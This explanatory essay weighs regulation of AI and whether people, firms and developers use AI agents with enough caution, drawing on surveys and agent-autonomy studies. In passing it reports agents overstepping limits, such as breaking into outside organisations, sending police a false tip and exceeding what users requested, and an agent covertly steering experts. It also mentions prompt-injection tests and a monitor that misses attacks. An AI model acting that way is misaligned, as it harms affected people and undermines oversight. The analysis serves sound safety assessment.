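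The Brookings Institution article on lessons from history also concludes that governments should regulate the effects of AI and not the technology itself. It argues that the United States regulated railway rates and worker safety instead of tracks and switches. This is good advice where one name covers many different activities, as with AI, but history supports it less than the article suggests. The 1852 Act regulated the boilers themselves, and in 1893 Congress protected railway workers by requiring particular equipment, including automatic couplers. When a known design fault causes the harm, regulating the design is often the most direct remedy.

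The argument against waiting is that people get hurt in the meantime and, as Collingridge warned, practices become harder to change. Boiler explosions killed about 1,560 people on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852, between the weak Act and the strong one. The Franklin Institute had finished its experiments before 1839, but it printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the government published long extracts in an edition of 10,000. Much of the delay therefore produced no new knowledge. If pressure tests had prevented half of the deaths, they would have saved almost 800 people.

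A government can make rules in stages, starting with duties that remain useful even if its first guess about the danger is wrong, such as reporting incidents, keeping records and letting independent inspectors test a product. These duties also produce evidence for later rules. Detailed limits can follow in a technical standard with a fixed date for revision, so that they do not stay in force after the machines they were written for become obsolete. Requiring approval before release places the heaviest burden on both users and companies, so it makes most sense for products that could do severe or irreversible harm.

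A regulator could immediately require the invoice assistant's maker to report every wrong payment and give inspectors access to the logs. After a year of reports, engineers and insurers would know whether $2,000 was a sensible limit for payments without human confirmation. They could write the limit into a standard and adjust it as the evidence changed. While the limit worked, the regulator would have little reason to require a license for the assistant. An agent that could move a company's entire bank balance in one step would need approval before release.

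## Judging whether AI tools are used with enough caution now

Most rules for AI are too new to have changed much, so for now the safety of AI tools depends on the people who build, deploy and use them. Their caution should be judged by a standard they could fail. A reasonable standard is that a tool's permissions, the checks on it and the means to stop it should be adequate for the worst plausible result of its use, not just the average one.

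The average loss is a poor guide to how much caution a tool needs, because it can be tiny even when individual losses are large. The invoice assistant described earlier costs its average user 20 cents a month in wrong payments, which would hardly justify any precaution, but a single wrong payment costs the affected user $20,000. A result is plausible if a similar tool has already caused it or if one ordinary mistake could, which excludes disasters that would need a long series of coincidences.

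*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action an agent takes, and that developers relax approval requirements only when an agent has proved reliable.

### What three uses require

| Use | Worst plausible result | Permissions | Checks | Means to stop |
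|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | The user acts on a false statement or sends it to someone | The tool sees only the documents it needs and can't send anything | The user reads the draft and looks up any claim that matters | Discard the draft |
| Editing code with backups | The agent deletes the project or leaks a password | The agent can change only the project folder, and can't reach passwords, live systems or the backups | Someone runs tests and reviews all the changes before release | Interrupt the agent and restore the backup |
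| Acting on live customer records | The agent alters or discloses thousands of records | The agent can reach only the records the task needs, with a limit on changes per hour | Staff rehearse on a copy, software checks each action and a person approves large changes | The system halts the agent at the limit, and a named person can cut off its access |

A firm fails the standard if it lacks one of these precautions and has nothing else that does the same job, even if it has never had an accident. A tool that often makes mistakes can pass as long as people catch the mistakes or can undo them.

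An instruction to be careful does not count as a permission limit. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study of about 7,500 runs of coding agents. When the researchers removed one sentence telling Claude Code to get the user's consent, the share of runs in which it did more than the user had asked rose from 0 to 17.1 percent. In another study, researchers gave three agents 2,208 vague requests for work on computer systems. The agents broke at least one of their limits in 56 to 68 percent of runs. An agent might carry out a deletion correctly but on the wrong server. Ordinary requests are often clearer than these, so the rate in real use is probably lower, but the mistake is plausible enough to plan for.

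*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

### Anthropic's study of a million actions

The most reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyzed 998,481 tool calls by agents that the company's customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible.

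Most of these actions therefore needed little caution. But the 0.8 percent that were irreversible still amount to about 8,000 actions, and the sample is a small part of what agents do. If agents everywhere take a billion actions a day, the same rate would make eight million of them irreversible. If one in 1,000 of those is a mistake, agents would make 8,000 irreversible mistakes a day.

The averages also don't show whether the safeguards are in the right places. Actions without an apparent safeguard are 25 times as common as irreversible ones, so they could include all of the irreversible actions or none of them. Discouragingly, a person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of actions on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Complex tasks give an agent more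 opportunities to do something unexpected, though they are not always dangerous.

Anthropic acknowledges several limits to the study. It covers only the company's own models in late 2025 and early 2026. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the underlying data, and in their validation tests Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement. The true figure may therefore be below 73 percent, although some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually test a change and reverse it, so the results may be too reassuring about banks or hospitals.

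The study also found that new Claude Code users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one request), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that as they gain experience, people move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

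This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of close supervision. A user who is asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some increase was likely once those prompts were gone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10 percent of turns. Only 32 percent of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, while others happened because it was slow or the user already had enough help. If the same share applies to experienced users, they correct Claude or supply missing information in about 3 percent of turns. Perhaps no more than 3 percent needed it, but the study did not measure how many mistakes users missed.

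Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The share spent on operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 percent in October 2025 to 21 percent in April 2026. Mistakes in this kind of work are more likely to affect customers immediately. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. These figures exclude sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

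### Whether a person's involvement is a real check

Human involvement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In Anthropic's August experiment, testers rejected only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a later trial, which suggests that experts may also defer to an agent on questions of judgement. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an imaginary advice programme for farms. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable answers. The researchers instructed the agent to favour one answer, chosen at random, and did not tell the analysts.

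The analysts chose the agent's answer 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Some had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in only 6 percent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15 percent said where the arguments came from.

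Both answers were defensible and the agent had instructions to argue for one of them, so this does not show that the analysts were careless. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the main analysis.

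The trial still weakens the case for relying on people to review an agent's plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, which seemed to show that they were paying attention, but even an expert may approve a poor plan if the agent argues well for it. Reviewers could guard against this by writing down their preferred method and their reasons before reading the agent's proposal, although the analysts who switched show that this may not be enough.

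### Surveys of firms

Firms' own answers are more worrying. Three recent surveys asked about precautions the standard requires. They appear in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Mascellino (2026), *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

| Reported by | Who answered | Commercial interest | Main result |
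|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | The article names no sponsor, but the only expert it quotes works for Illumio, which sells security software | 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards |
| Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, compiled it for Cequence Security | 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 32.7% applied least privilege |
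| ITPro | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Salt Security, whose research arm produced it, sells protection against such failures | 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly |

At least 61 percent of the firms in the Cequence survey must have been confident about their agents' access without applying least privilege. Some may have limited access in other ways. But many seem not to know what their agents can do, since 47 percent had no reliable list of the agents they were running. The survey that Help Net Security describes found a similar gap. In that survey, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent took.

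Security companies benefit when these results look alarming, so their incident counts deserve the most suspicion. In Salt Security's survey, 49.8 percent had confirmed or suspected that an agent did something unintended, unexpected or unauthorised in the past year, a definition broad enough to include misfiling a document. Admissions of missing controls are more believable, because a manager has little reason to invent them. Even if twice as many firms had these controls as reported, a third would not apply least privilege and about two-thirds could not stop an agent automatically.

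A firm without an automatic stop may still meet the standard if its agent works slowly or has a strict limit on changes. Otherwise, people may react too late. An agent that changes one record a second will change 3,600 in an hour, and 54.5 percent of respondents in the Cequence survey needed hours and manual work to contain an agent that had exceeded its task.

The most independent survey is DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of UK organisations in late 2025. About 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24 percent of those had security practices to manage its risks. That low share is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because the group includes firms that had not started using AI and small businesses that may use nothing riskier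 than a chatbot. Ordinary precautions also help against AI mistakes. Among all businesses, 74 percent kept secure cloud backups and 73 percent restricted administrator rights, but only 25 percent had a formal incident response plan.

### Are firms tightening their limits?

Many firms tightly limit what their AI agents can do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey of 500 large firms by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60 percent said their most advanced agents performed simple tasks that followed fixed rules, and only 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells IT services and has no obvious interest in making its customers look timid. But a single survey can't show whether these limits are getting tighter, and some firms may keep agents to simple tasks because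 they haven't found a way to use them for more, rather than out of caution.

There is some evidence that firms stop projects they consider unsafe. In the Cequence survey, firms had paused indefinitely or ended 30 percent of their agent pilots, and security concerns were a major factor in nearly half of those cases. However, many firms left the agents' passwords and access in place after the pilots ended, so the hazard remained.

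*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Strong governance and access controls were among the highest priorities for 45 percent of the managers, and deploying AI as quickly as possible was for 26 percent. They also wanted faster approval of AI projects, and more than half said their AI systems could act without routine review. The only executive quoted runs Avanade, a consultancy that advises firms on AI.

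In practice, human oversight of AI seems to have loosened. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 70 percent said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year ago. An Illumio executive told Help Net Security that firms mean to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Requiring fewer approvals is not necessarily careless, since people are poor at checking routine requests, but other controls have to replace them. Only a quarter of survey respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

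### How often ordinary users check

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no security department, so the main safeguard is checking the answer. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected US adults. The poll found that 51 percent used AI for research, up from 37 percent in April 2025, and 20 percent asked it for medical advice. Only 21 percent trusted its information most of the time or almost always.

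Such scepticism does not always lead to checking. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a survey of 2,127 adults by the marketing agency Clear Spark Digital, found that 17.4 percent of AI users said they always verified what it told them and about 12 percent said they rarely or never did. Some used a weak check, with 41 percent asking the same tool follow-up questions. The agency recruited its respondents online, and its sample probably includes too many AI enthusiasts, since only 2.4 percent had never used AI to find information, while 27 percent in Quinnipiac's poll had never used AI at all.

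F-Secure, which sells security software to consumers, surveyed 1,500 AI users in the United States and Britain. *Fluency should raise the standard of proof* (Neely, 2026) reports that 70 percent checked answers only sometimes, rarely or never, most commonly because the answer "sounded right". Among people who used AI heavily for many purposes, 59.7 percent accepted answers unchecked, compared with 28.6 percent of those who kept to low-stakes tasks. If these figures are accurate, the people with the most at stake check the least. Some people may not know they need to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check* reports that nearly half were unaware that AI can give incorrect information.

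People don't need to verify every answer, since they can judge a synonym or a dinner idea by looking at it. Checking matters more before an important decision, and F-Secure found that one in four people had acted on AI advice about a major health, money or relationship decision.

Experiments suggest that people are bad at sensing when an answer needs checking. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome and two colleagues asked 3,132 people difficult questions in five experiments (also reported by TecnoAndroid). Participants could always say they did not know, but they did so much less often when they saw an AI suggestion, which was deliberately wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Real AI tools are right much more often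 than these suggestions, so the damage in daily life is smaller, but the experiments show that people get little warning when a tool is wrong.

Professional training does not always prevent careless use of AI. By mid-2026 a public database listed more than 1,500 court filings with citations generated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Kurir's *Koristimo AI mnogo više nego što mu verujemo*. Courts fined some of the lawyers for citing cases that did not exist. More lawyers use AI now and more people look for its mistakes, so the increase does not prove that lawyers have become less careful. But these lawyers could have looked up a citation in minutes and had a strong reason to do so.

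### What differs from earlier technologies

Developers can correct an AI tool much faster than anyone could correct earlier products. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while leaded petrol was still sold somewhere in the world 99 years after the first warning. An update can also change users' habits. When Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code, the check reached many users who would never have looked for the setting. William Rollins, by contrast, had to persuade doctors to shield their X-ray tubes, and few listened.

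*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns, however, that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. A developer also has to notice a problem before using them, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover that its model had accessed the Australian Medicare portal.

Most uses of AI do little harm. Any neglected high-pressure boiler could kill the people beside it, but the risk from an AI model depends on its task. The same model may write a birthday speech in one office and change medical records in another. Strict precautions are practical for the dangerous uses because those uses are a small part of the total. However, a user who has seen hundreds of harmless results may become too relaxed to notice when the next task is riskier.

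AI tools have spread far faster than earlier technologies, which cancels much of the advantage of being able to repair them quickly. Suppose a fault in ChatGPT lasts only five days but affects all 1.2 billion weekly users each day. The total exposure would be the same as from a fault lasting more than 16 years in a product with a million daily users.

People also found uses for earlier technologies that the inventors did not foresee, but more slowly. Shoe shops began to use X-rays 25 years after Roentgen discovered them, and only after a manufacturer had designed and sold a special cabinet. A user can invent a new use for an AI agent by typing a sentence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people therefore have to supervise an agent while it works, as well as test it beforehand.

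These differences make AI easier to manage than X-rays or leaded petrol when a fault shows up quickly and its effects can be reversed. Fast adoption makes AI harder to manage when a harm appears slowly or cannot be undone, and in those cases the history of earlier technologies is a more serious warning.

### Verdicts on individuals, firms and developers

The confidence levels below are judgements about the evidence, not calculations.

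**Individuals** are careful enough in most of what they do with AI, because most of it is low-stakes, but too many rely on unchecked answers about health, money and law. Confidence in this verdict is about 65 percent, because the best experiment used suggestions that were always wrong, and the surveys mostly measure how often people check answers, not whether they check the important ones. A more useful survey would ask people about the last important decision they made with AI and what they did to confirm the advice.

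As a group, firms that let agents act on live systems are not careful enough. Confidence in this judgment is about 80 percent, because large gaps remain even after a generous discount for the sellers' interests. The share of firms that fail is much less certain. Firms that keep their agents to simple tasks with little access probably pass, even if they have no written AI policy. A firm can test itself in an afternoon by listing what one agent can change, then timing how long staff take to stop it when told to without warning.

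Developers were not careful enough in their own testing in 2026. Confidence in this judgment is about 95 percent because the failures are on record. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* adds that Claude sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an internal test, and that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. A model with internet access may take actions that affect the real world, so the test environments should have prevented these. The companies sensibly paused and made repairs afterwards, but no outsider has yet shown that the new barriers work.

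Developers' products have better safeguards than their tests did. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that the evaluation company Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks on Claude models in auto mode, hiding malicious instructions in material such as websites and documents, and that none succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 1 in 240, and attackers will look for new kinds. In a separate test by Apollo Research, the automated check missed 7 percent of simulated attacks even after Anthropic had improved it.

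Such products are probably safe enough (about 70 percent confidence) to edit files that have good backups. A check that misses even a few percent of attacks is not enough by itself to protect live customer records, so the employer still has to set permissions and limit the damage an attack could do.
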